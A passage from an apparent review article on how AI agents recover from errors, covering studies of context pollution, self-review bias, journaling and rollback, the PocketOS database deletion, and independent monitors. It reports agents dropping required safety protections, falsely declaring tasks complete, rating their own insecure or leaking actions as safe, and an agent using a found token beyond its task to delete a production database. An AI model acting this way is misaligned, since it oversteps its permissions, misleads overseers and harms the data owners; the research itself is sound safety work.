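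Agents dropped a protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the faults were aimed at the safeguards. They did so in 9 of 247 runs when the faults were placed at random, partly because fewer of those faults hit a safeguard. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where it dropped a protection, so a test that checked only the result would have counted those 39 as successes.

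Recovery explains only part of the lost protection, because agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no planted fault (33.5%). The models varied widely. When faults targeted the safeguards, DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36.

Better feedback did not reliably help. In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues gave some agents a tool for checking whether a protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even though the tool had correctly reported that the protection was not in place.

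In a third experiment, software outside the agent checked each sensitive operation and refused any that lacked its protection. Without this gate, and with the safeguards failing, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks but kept the protections in only 19. Qwen Plus completed 30 and kept them in 7. With the gate, the researchers saw no lost protection in any of the 576 scheduled runs, with or without faults. This result would be expected from a gate that covers every route to an operation.

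The gate kept some tasks from being finished. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks under faults when the gate only blocked actions, and safely completed 21 of 33 when the gate also reported which protection was missing and how to obtain it.

*SecondChance*, a benchmark from November 2026, also separates correcting an error from recovering completely. GPT-6.1-sol, the best model tested, recovered completely 16% of the time unaided and 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, only 72 of 1,437 runs with a plan (5%) ended in complete recovery. The benchmark includes some errors that nobody can fix and others with no known fix, which may lower these rates. But some runs also fell short of complete recovery after the error was corrected. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors with a plan but never recovered completely.

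## What a failed run does to the next attempt and to self-review

A failed attempt leaves the agent with altered files and databases, and with a context full of the commands, error messages and reasoning that led to the failure. If the agent simply tries again, it starts from both. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) calls these leftovers context pollution. Letta develops agents and software for managing their context, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

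### Starting from another model's failed run

Letta measured how a failed run affects the next attempt using Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Letta had GPT-4o mini, a small model, attempt the tasks from a clean start and kept only the failed runs. Five other models then started where those runs had ended. Models scored an average of 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% from a failed run.

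The models' ranking also changed when they started from a failed run instead of a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest clean-start score, 34.8%, but fell to third. GPT-5 rose to first, though its clean-start score was only 20.2%. Letta concludes that recovering from earlier mistakes is a separate ability from solving a task afresh. Five models are too few to establish that, especially when the average score is so low that a few tasks could change the order.

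Letta also varied what the new model received. Models did best when they got the altered machine and no account of the earlier run, though they still did much worse than from a clean start. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered their scores, and adding the full list lowered them further. Letta does not say how large these differences were.

The failures in this test came from GPT-4o mini, so the results don't show how well an agent recovers from its own failures. A stronger model might spot a weak model's mistakes more easily than its own, or be less misled by reasoning it would not have produced itself.

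Keeping only the failed runs may also have selected harder tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. From a clean start, a strong model solves 18 of the easy tasks and 8 of the hard ones, so it scores 26%. If GPT-4o mini solves every easy task and no hard one, only the hard tasks remain in the recovery test, and the strong model would score 10% even if the failed runs did it no harm. These numbers are invented and extreme, but the 26.3% is a score for the original benchmark, which probably included tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve. But selection cannot explain why scores were lowest with the full history, because all three versions used the same failed runs.

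### Errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in a much simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were nearly perfect at each step when they did it separately. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

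Some decline is inevitable in a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. The number of steps at which that chance falls to one half is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which gives about 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time, and about 34 for one that is right 98% of the time. The formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the run went on.

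The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too did worse when some were wrong.

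Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training language models to predict how a text continues, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the stability. Letta's ranking loosely fits this finding, since the reasoning model o4-mini had the lowest clean-start score but recovered much better than the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. But adding numbers is easier to restart than most work, such as repairing a database, where an agent usually has to rely on some of its earlier work.

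Sinha and colleagues also read labelled failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, since an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may instead lack the knowledge to do anything else.

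Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, examined which part of the history harms the next attempt. He compared how likely six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, were to write a particular faulty tool call before and after the history recorded that the call had failed. With four possible actions to choose from, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, though one would expect the error message to lower it.

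Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the effect remained, and he attributes 83% of it to the text of the call, which the model tends to copy once it is in the context, whatever the system replied. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The tendency to copy weakened as the models got larger, so it may matter much less in the far larger models that run most commercial agents.

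If each failure makes the next one more likely, retries help an agent less than they would if the attempts were independent. Gumaan cites a model that Yang (2026) fitted to results from a coding benchmark, where assuming independence overestimated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

### How much history to keep

These findings seem to favour giving a new attempt as little history as possible, but an agent with no history has to work out what has already happened. *ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and has them resume from the current state of the system. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash completed an average of 41.7% of tasks without an interruption and 28.0% with one. The resuming agent received either no earlier context, a structured summary, or a summary plus all the earlier actions. Agents did better with the summary alone than with the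 full history added in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption.

Winning 11 of 18 comparisons is weak support for summaries. If summaries and fuller histories were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 11 about half the time by chance. But the result counts against the assumption that more history is always better. In some runs, the extra detail steered the agent too strongly.

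KC and Budathoki (2026) found in *Handoff Debt* that more history helped. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent take over the same files. The second agent received either the files alone or the files with the full trace or one of two kinds of notes. The first agent always used a Qwen model, and the second used one of three models.

| Model that took over | Tasks solved from files alone | Tasks solved with the full trace | Median events from files alone | Median events with the full trace |
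|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The trace saved the new agent more than half the work, counted in agent actions and tool replies. Notes saved less, and they had a statistically clear effect on the share of tasks solved only for Devstral.

Unlike in Letta's test, many of these runs were going well. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already solved the task, and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the history also helped when the first agent had failed a test and begun to fix the code. In those cases, the best form of history raised the share of tasks solved by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. KC and Budathoki had told the new agents to treat the history as evidence and to check the files before relying on it. That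 instruction may have protected them from the earlier agent's mistakes, but the study did not test its effect separately.

An agent's history can also include a successful repair. In the recorded runs Duan and colleagues studied, 79.4% of later recoveries from the same type of error took no more steps than the earlier recovery.

How well an agent can resume a task from notes depends on which facts the notes record. In a small pilot with one model, *The Agent Board* (2026) compared resuming from the full history with resuming from notes the agent had written. When a checklist specified which facts to record, the agent succeeded in all 20 runs with the longest history, as it did when it reread everything. The prompt shrank from 8,308 tokens, the units of text a model reads, to 639. When the agent chose what to record, it sometimes left out a fact that it could not recover later, and it did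 so more often as the history grew. Writing the checklist note also used tokens, so a single handover used slightly more tokens in total than rereading the history.

### When the history and the system disagree

The accuracy of an agent's history may matter more than its length. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents mid-task, changed either the history or the system, and had another model continue from that point.

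In their first experiment, an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and entering them. The researchers chose 319 moments after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with one of four histories, always with the wrong value still in the grid. The score is the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

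| History the new model received | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| A history altered to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| The original history and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original history and a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value | 66% |

The right value appears in both the altered history and the truthful note, but only the note helped. One explanation is that a model uses its history to work out what remains to be done, so it skips an entry that the history shows as finished. Another is that the note worked better because it arrived as a message from the user. The 24-step limit may also have affected the result, since models reached it in 80.1% of runs with the altered history and 60.3% with the truthful note.

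The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. The researchers paused an agent just after it had changed a database. They then either kept or undid the change, and separately set the recorded reply to success or failure. The same two models continued the task.

| State of the database | Tasks completed after a failure message | Tasks completed after a success message |
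|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 45% | 28% |
| The change is present | 38% | 49% |

In each row, the models did better when the message was true. When the researchers added six more models, the pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models.

The Gemini CLI agent belongs in the top right of the table, because its context recorded a new folder that did not exist on the disk. An administrator trying to repair damage can put an agent in the same position by restoring a database from a backup without telling the agent, whose context then still records changes that no longer exist. Software that shortens or edits an agent's history can also create a mismatch if it removes a mistake from the text while the damage remains. The experiments measured how such mismatches affect the next attempt, but not how often they occur, because the researchers created them in AppWorld at moments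 they chose.

### Reviewing one's own work in the same conversation

Someone has to check a repair, and the most convenient reviewer is the agent that made it. Coding agents often review their own changes before submitting them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge an action differently when the conversation presents it as their own. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

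One of their tests used patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which ones worked. The models also rated how likely each patch was to be correct, under three arrangements:

- **Same turn:** the model writes a patch and rates it in the same reply.
- **Later turn:** the model writes a patch in one reply, and the user asks for a rating in the next message.
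- **Fresh context:** the patch arrives in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

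| Arrangement | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

These scores appear to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average over the ten models. Most of the gap arose because the model rated faulty patches higher when they were its own work. Its ratings of working patches rose less. An AUROC of 0.99 also means these patches were easy to judge in a fresh context, and the gap might differ for harder ones.

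To test whether the drop occurred because the wording of a follow-up question led to more lenient ratings, Khullar and colleagues placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's side of the conversation, as though Claude had written them. Claude's ratings still reached an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn arrangements. The bias was strongest when a model had actually written what it was judging.

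Testing a reviewer on a fixed collection of patches by other models or people is convenient, but it can mislead developers. The reviewer may look almost perfect on those patches however it is set up, and then miss more faults when it reviews its own code.

Telling a model who wrote an insecure patch had little effect on how risky the model rated it. In fresh contexts, a model's average ratings for the same patches usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the request attributed them to the model itself, another model or no one. The bias appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation, so a developer can't remove it just by telling the agent to treat its work as someone else's.

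When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The same tendency affected judgements about safety. In one test, instructions hidden in a project's files led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals towards greater caution were five to ten times rarer.

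Khullar and colleagues ran short tests and did not study long tasks with many actions, or reviews done after software has condensed a long conversation. An agent that has worked for hours may no longer recognise its early actions as its own, or it may have built so much on them that it judges them even more leniently.

### The self-correction blind spot

A lenient rating does not show whether a model would go on to fix the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested correction directly. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. He defines the self-correction blind spot as

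blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its success rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning. Because the errors were identical in both positions, the models could often have corrected the ones in their own replies but did not.

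Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", to check whether the blind spot came from a scarcity of corrections in training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical answer had none. The typical example had 30 in one collection of text from reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected errors slightly more often in their own replies than in the user's message.

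That result seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning did not reduce self-attribution bias, but the two studies gave models different tasks. Tsui's models had to reach a correct answer, so they could find the mistake by working through the problem again. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which a model can give without redoing the work. Tsui also planted the errors, and self-attribution bias was weaker for work the model had not produced. A reasoning model may therefore correct a wrong sum in its reply and still overrate the safety of its own patch.

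Both studies suggest that the text's position in the conversation matters. Chat software marks each passage as coming from the user or the model. In two small models, Tsui found that the internal activity after the same error differed consistently depending on whether it appeared in the user's message or the model's reply. When he shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's message, the models generally corrected more of the errors in their own replies.

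### False reports of success

When an agent announces that it has finished, it is reviewing its own work in the same context. Pakhomov and colleagues counted how often such announcements were wrong on one benchmark. In the 1,350 ordinary runs from which they drew their grid-filling examples, the agent declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of those (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as entered.

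The confirmation was accurate in the narrow sense that the system had stored what the agent sent, but the agent had sent the wrong thing. The researchers also checked 72 successful changes in AppWorld, and all 72 had taken effect in the database. A read-after-write check would have exposed the Gemini CLI agent's missing folder, but it would not catch errors in what the agent sent, since the value it read back would match the one the agent meant to enter. Catching those errors requires checking the value against its source or the user's request.

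The 37% applies only to the tasks tested. Researchers can adjust the benchmark's difficulty, and a harder set of tasks would probably produce more false reports. The count also does not show why the agents were wrong. Self-attribution bias may have made them too confident in their entries, but an agent that misread the task would sincerely report success even without the bias. To distinguish these causes, a researcher could show the finished grids to the same model in a fresh context and see how many of the 393 errors it found.

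### What a fresh context repairs

A simple remedy is to start the same model in a new conversation and give it the task, the current state of the system and the work to be checked, but not the earlier reasoning. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its record into a new context for review. For GPT-5's patches, this reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from 11% to 1%. Developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation because it is simple and saves money by reusing the stored processing of that conversation.

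Showing a model less of its history can also interrupt self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This worked because the model needed only the latest total for the next sum. Asking models to recheck their earlier work at every turn was less effective. The rechecking filled the context sooner, and some models made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

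When an agent retries a task, however, an empty context can lead it to repeat the original mistake. Gumaan tested the common advice to delete a failed tool call and try again. This produced the most repetition of the methods he compared, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats and no improvement in task success. Deleting the failure restores the text that led the model to make the faulty call, so the model is likely to make it again. The new context has to differ in some useful way, for example by including a short description of what failed.

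A fresh context also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as though a user had made them. With only the apparent source changed, the models caught just 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes. They may lack the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have it and still miss them. The result for GPT-5's patches may have been much better because the model was stronger and the faults were easier to see.

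The new context can also inherit a false belief if the operator includes the failed agent's summary. The truthful notes in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment show that an accurate account of the damage is useful, but that account has to come from a new reading of the system. A new context also doesn't repair the files. A fresh reviewer may immediately see that an invoice is missing, but it has no more access to the nightly backup than the agent that overwrote the invoice.

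In the earlier calculation, c was the share of damaging actions caused by a fault the agent carries into the repair. A fresh context lowers c to the extent that those faults are in the conversation. It doesn't remove faults in the model or in the tools it gets information from, and a different model may share some of the first model's weaknesses.

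## Restoring the system without the agent's help

Some recovery software saves copies of the system while the agent works, checks each result against a fixed rule, and restores the old state when a check fails. It follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand and never consults a model, so false information in the agent's context can't spoil the repair.

### Recovery blocks and supervisors

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientist Brian Randell published a design for programs that could survive their own bugs. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, describe how a group at Newcastle University developed it. The central device is the recovery block, which holds several routines that do the same job in different ways. The lecture notes *Backward error recovery* write its structure like this:

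ensure T, by P, else by Q, else error

A recovery block has a primary routine, an alternate, and an acceptance test that checks whether the result is good enough to use. While the primary routine runs, the system saves the old value of every shared variable it changes. If the result passes the test, the program moves on. If the result fails or the primary routine cannot finish, the system restores the old values and runs the alternate, which starts without any of the primary routine's damage. If the alternate fails too, the block reports an error. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, classes the scheme as standby redundancy because each alternate runs only after all the earlier routines have failed.

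A recovery block doesn't need a diagnosis of the fault. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a 1983 report for NASA, Melliar-Smith notes that most systems have to recover from an error but can often keep running without removing the fault that caused it.

The method assumes that the specification is correct, that the acceptance test recognises errors, and that the routines are independent of each other and of the test. Melliar-Smith considered independence the main concern. An agent that writes the acceptance test for its own work is likely to violate that independence, because a misreading of the task would affect both the work and the test.

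Joe Armstrong's doctoral thesis (2003) describes a way to make a separate process responsible for recovery. It uses Erlang, a programming language that he and colleagues created at the telecoms company Ericsson. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. A worker process stops when it hits an error it cannot handle. Another process, its supervisor, is notified of the crash and starts a new worker from a known state. If workers crash too often within a set period, the supervisor stops as well, and the supervisor above it handles the problem.

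Limiting repeated attempts is useful for agents, because they achieve little when the fault persists. But a supervisor reacts to crashes, and an agent that has overwritten an invoice usually keeps running. An operator therefore needs acceptance tests as well as a supervisor.

### A folder move, step by step

For an agent, these parts can sit in a program between the model and its tools. The program keeps a journal, which is a list of actions stored where the agent cannot edit it. It writes an entry before each action starts, so the action is recorded even if the program then crashes.

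Suppose an agent has to move two files from a folder called "work" to a new folder called "archive". It first tries to create "archive" beside "work", where it has no permission to write. The engineers have already approved another location inside "work".

| What happens | Journal entry | Files on disk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The program copies both files to separate storage | Checkpoint 1: a.txt, b.txt | work: a.txt, b.txt |
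| The agent asks for a new folder beside "work" | Action 1 started | No change |
| The command fails, and the program finds no new folder | Action 1 failed its test | No change |
| The program compares the disk with the checkpoint | At checkpoint 1, nothing to restore | No change |
| The program creates "archive" inside "work" and finds it there | Action 2 started, then passed | work: a.txt, b.txt, and an empty "archive" |
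| The program moves a.txt and checks both folders | Action 3 started, then passed | work: b.txt; archive: a.txt |
| The program moves b.txt and crashes | Action 4 started | archive: a.txt, b.txt |
| The program restarts and checks both folders | Action 4 passed on inspection | archive: a.txt, b.txt |

The check after the first command is the one the Gemini CLI agent skipped. Here the program always runs it itself, so no file moves until the destination exists. After a move, the program checks that the file in the new folder matches the checkpoint copy and that the old folder no longer contains it. If a.txt had arrived damaged, the program would have rolled back by copying the file from the checkpoint to "work" and deleting the damaged version.

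Chang and Zhou (2026), in *Nexus*, measured how a journal affects run time and recovery in a system they developed for running agents. Each of the six stages in their test program added a record to a file. When nothing failed, the average run took 7.3 seconds without the journal and 8.2 seconds with it. When they killed the worker process after the third stage, recovery left an average of six duplicate records per run without the journal and none with it.

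Recovery was slow even with the journal. In both cases the task finished more than 100 seconds after the failure, largely because the system waited 90 seconds before treating the worker as dead. A shorter wait would speed up recovery but might lead the system to replace workers that were only slow.

### Matching the agent's context to the system

Suppose the program rolls the folder back after moving a.txt. If the agent's context still records the move as a success, the agent will look for the file in "archive". Pakhomov and colleagues found that models complete fewer tasks when their history doesn't match the state of the system.

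To prevent such a mismatch, the program can record the agent's position in its trace at each checkpoint, then cut the context back to that position when it restores the files. But Gumaan found that deleting a failed call from the context made small models more likely to repeat it, so the program should also add a short note, taken from the journal, about what failed and what it restored.

Matching restore points is harder when several agents or systems exchange information. Suppose a filing agent and a billing agent save their states at different times, and the filing agent fails at 11:00:

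- The filing agent returns to its 10:00 checkpoint, which cancels a message it sent to the billing agent at 10:30.
- The billing agent's 10:45 checkpoint includes that message, so it has to return to its previous one, from 9:30. This cancels a message it sent at 9:45.
- The filing agent's 10:00 checkpoint includes the 9:45 message, so the filing agent has to go back even further.

Randell and Xu explain that a single error can make a group of interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if they do not coordinate. Randell called this the domino effect. His remedy was the "conversation", in which a group of processes save their states on entry, exchange messages only with each other, and leave only when all have passed their tests. If one fails, they all return to their saved states.

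### Operations with an unknown outcome

In the folder example, the program crashed after moving b.txt but before recording the result. It could look in both folders to find out whether the file had been moved. An outside service, such as a bank, may offer no way to check whether an action went through.

Chang and Zhou reproduced this problem with another six-stage program. They killed the agent just after an outside service had carried out stage three but before the result reached the journal. They ran each of four designs six times.

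| Recovery design | Duplicate effects in six runs |
|---|---|
| No journal | 18 |
| A journal that pauses when the outcome is unknown, followed by a retry from the caller | 6 |
| A journal that continues automatically because the developer has declared that the action can be reconciled | 6 |
| The same journal, with a service that recognises repeated requests | 0 |

Runs without a journal averaged three duplicates each, as expected if the new agent repeated the first three stages. The two designs in the middle rows averaged one per run, which fits a repeat of stage three alone. All 24 runs produced the final output, so testing the output would not have revealed the duplicates.

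Each action has an identifier. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the service treats it as a retry and doesn't apply the action again. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Chang and Zhou note that the documentation for Dapr, another system for running long tasks, recommends making outside actions idempotent because Dapr may run them more than once.

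Another remedy is for the outside device to save a receipt for each command and resend the receipt until the server acknowledges it. Chang and Zhou tested this with Android software. When they blocked the result on its way to the server, the server eventually recorded the command as complete in all four runs with receipts and in none of the four without them. The device clicked exactly once in every run. The receipts delayed the next command by several seconds in some runs. Chang and Zhou did not test a crash after the click but before the receipt was saved, which would again leave the outcome unknown.

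If the service neither recognises duplicates nor lets the program look up past requests, no journal can solve the problem. The program must either retry and risk doing the action twice, or stop and risk not doing it at all. A duplicate line in a log may be harmless, but for a payment it is usually better to stop and ask someone to check. In the tests, stopping alone prevented no duplicates, because the caller then retried the action.

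### Compensation and later work

A rollback cannot undo an email that someone has read, so the program has to use a compensating action, which offsets the effect of the original one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this, called sagas, in 1987. Each step in a long task has a matching compensating action, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

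Suppose an agent books a flight, charges the customer and emails an itinerary, and then finds no hotel room available. The program sends a correction, refunds the charge and cancels the flight. The customer still has two emails, and the airline may keep a fee. The refund request can also time out, leaving it unclear whether the refund went through. Compensating actions should therefore be idempotent too, so that the program can retry them safely.

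A rollback can also do harm by erasing later legitimate work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's simulation. The cloud hosting company Railway reduces this risk when it restores backups of its customers' volumes, the virtual disks that hold their data. According to Railway's *Backups*, restoring a backup creates a new volume and leaves the old one in the project, disconnected but intact. The owner reviews the change before it takes effect and can still copy newer records from the old volume. Someone still has to identify those records and decide what to do if they conflict with the restored ones.

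### Rerouting when a tool fails

When a tool fails but nothing needs restoring, a fixed rule can choose another way to finish the task. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that represents the available tools as a graph, with a weight for each step. A standard shortest-path algorithm picks the route with the lowest total weight. For a refund, this might go through the payment company Stripe and an email service, with a total weight of 4. If both fail, the router sets the weights for using them to infinity and recalculates. The best route now goes through another payment company, Razorpay, and a text message, with a total weight of 6. The router calls the model only if no route is left, so that the model can suggest a lesser goal that might still be worth pursuing.

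Bholani estimates that rerouting takes less than a millisecond, while an agent that reasons its way to an alternative takes 1 to 2.5 seconds. He tested the router in 19 scenarios involving customer support, travel booking and content moderation:

| Design | Scenarios handled correctly | Model calls | Failures without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent that consults the model at every step | 19 | 123 | 0 |
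| Workflow with fallbacks written in advance | 16 | 0 | 3 |

The workflow failed when several tools went down together in combinations its fallbacks did not cover. In one of these cases, a customer received a refund but no notification, and the workflow reported no error.

The tools and the model were both simulated, so these results show that the routing logic works but not how well it would perform with real services. The time for the model-driven agent is also an assumption, based on three to five calls of 300 to 500 milliseconds each. The comparison starts after the system detects a tool failure. If detection takes a ten-second timeout, recovery takes over ten seconds with either method.

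The router also relies on accurate reports of which tools have failed and on a map that someone has drawn by hand. The scenarios did not include tools that return wrong data or only partly fail. If Stripe made a refund but timed out before confirming it, a router that treated this as an outage would refund the customer a second time through Razorpay.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database on Railway. According to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. The AI Incident Database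 dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and Crane published his account the next day.

The deletion required a token, a string that works like a password for software. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used a single command to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

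Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings. The restored database also didn't match Stripe's records, so Stripe went on billing newer customers who no longer had accounts in the database.

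Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) described the three months' data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Neither mentions Railway's later restoration. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* does, but reports that a three-month gap remained.

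Railway's own statement contradicts them. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company announced that it had recovered the database and that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane also confirmed a recovery, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that Cooper restored the data within 30 minutes of learning about the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". A full recovery is therefore the best-supported account, though neither company has published a comparison of the records before and after.

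It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failures, but he does not explicitly say that the restored data came from them. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable", so those may still have existed. Either way, at least one copy survived the deletion the agent made with its token.

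According to Cooper, his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, but by then PocketOS had waited about two days. Railway did not explain the delay in its statement.

### Keeping backups beyond the agent's permissions

One command can remove both a database and a backup stored on the same volume. Such a backup may still help if someone enters a wrong figure or a program corrupts a table. To protect against an agent, a backup has to be stored where no credential within the agent's reach can delete or overwrite it. This includes credentials that nobody deliberately gave the agent, since the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

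Narrower tokens would help. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project but did not make the choice clear. Even with a token for one project, the agent could have deleted the production volume if that project contained it. A backup in a separate account, with credentials kept off the agent's computer, would survive that deletion.

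Railway has also changed how it handles deletions. Its website already delayed them by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. According to Abdelwahab, the delay now applies to both, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. A deleted volume can therefore be restored if someone notices before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours have passed and the data may be gone.

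How much a restoration recovers depends on the age of the backup. With a backup every 24 hours, the owner loses 12 hours of work on average after a sudden deletion. Damage that nobody notices for a while is harder to undo. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent began corrupting records 40 days before anyone noticed, only a monthly backup would be old enough to be clean. The owner would then have to merge it with more than a month of later work.

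A hosting company's backup may also not cover damage inside the database. After the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad asked the company to recover bookings and financial records that a database command had deleted (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer had no backups and pointed to Railway's statement about disaster backups. The accepted reply on the company's forum was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact. The customer had copied the database files before restarting anything and was trying to reconstruct the lost records from the database's journal.

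## Independent monitors that interrupt or steer an agent

A backup helps only if someone notices the damage before the backup expires, and it cannot undo a sent email. A monitor is a separate process that watches a running agent and can intervene before an error spreads. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others are language models instructed to look for problems. A monitor reads the agent's actions in a separate context, so self-attribution bias is less likely to affect its judgement.

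### What a monitor sees and what it can do

Most monitors read the agent's trace, including tool outputs. The trace also includes the agent's own account of events, which can be misleading, so some monitors also read the state of the system. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short programs that check proposed tool calls against the contents of a database and block any that break a rule. In one case, these checks improved safety and increased the share of tasks that ended in the correct state.

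A monitor that detects a possible problem can warn a person, advise the agent, hold back an action or stop the run. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reads each step of a model's reasoning as it appears and halts the model if it finds an error. *AgentTether* (2026) uses the least disruptive response available. It checks the agent after a tool has run but before the agent sees the result, and again before accepting any text the agent writes. The first check can stop the agent from building on a mistake, but it comes too late to prevent what the tool did.

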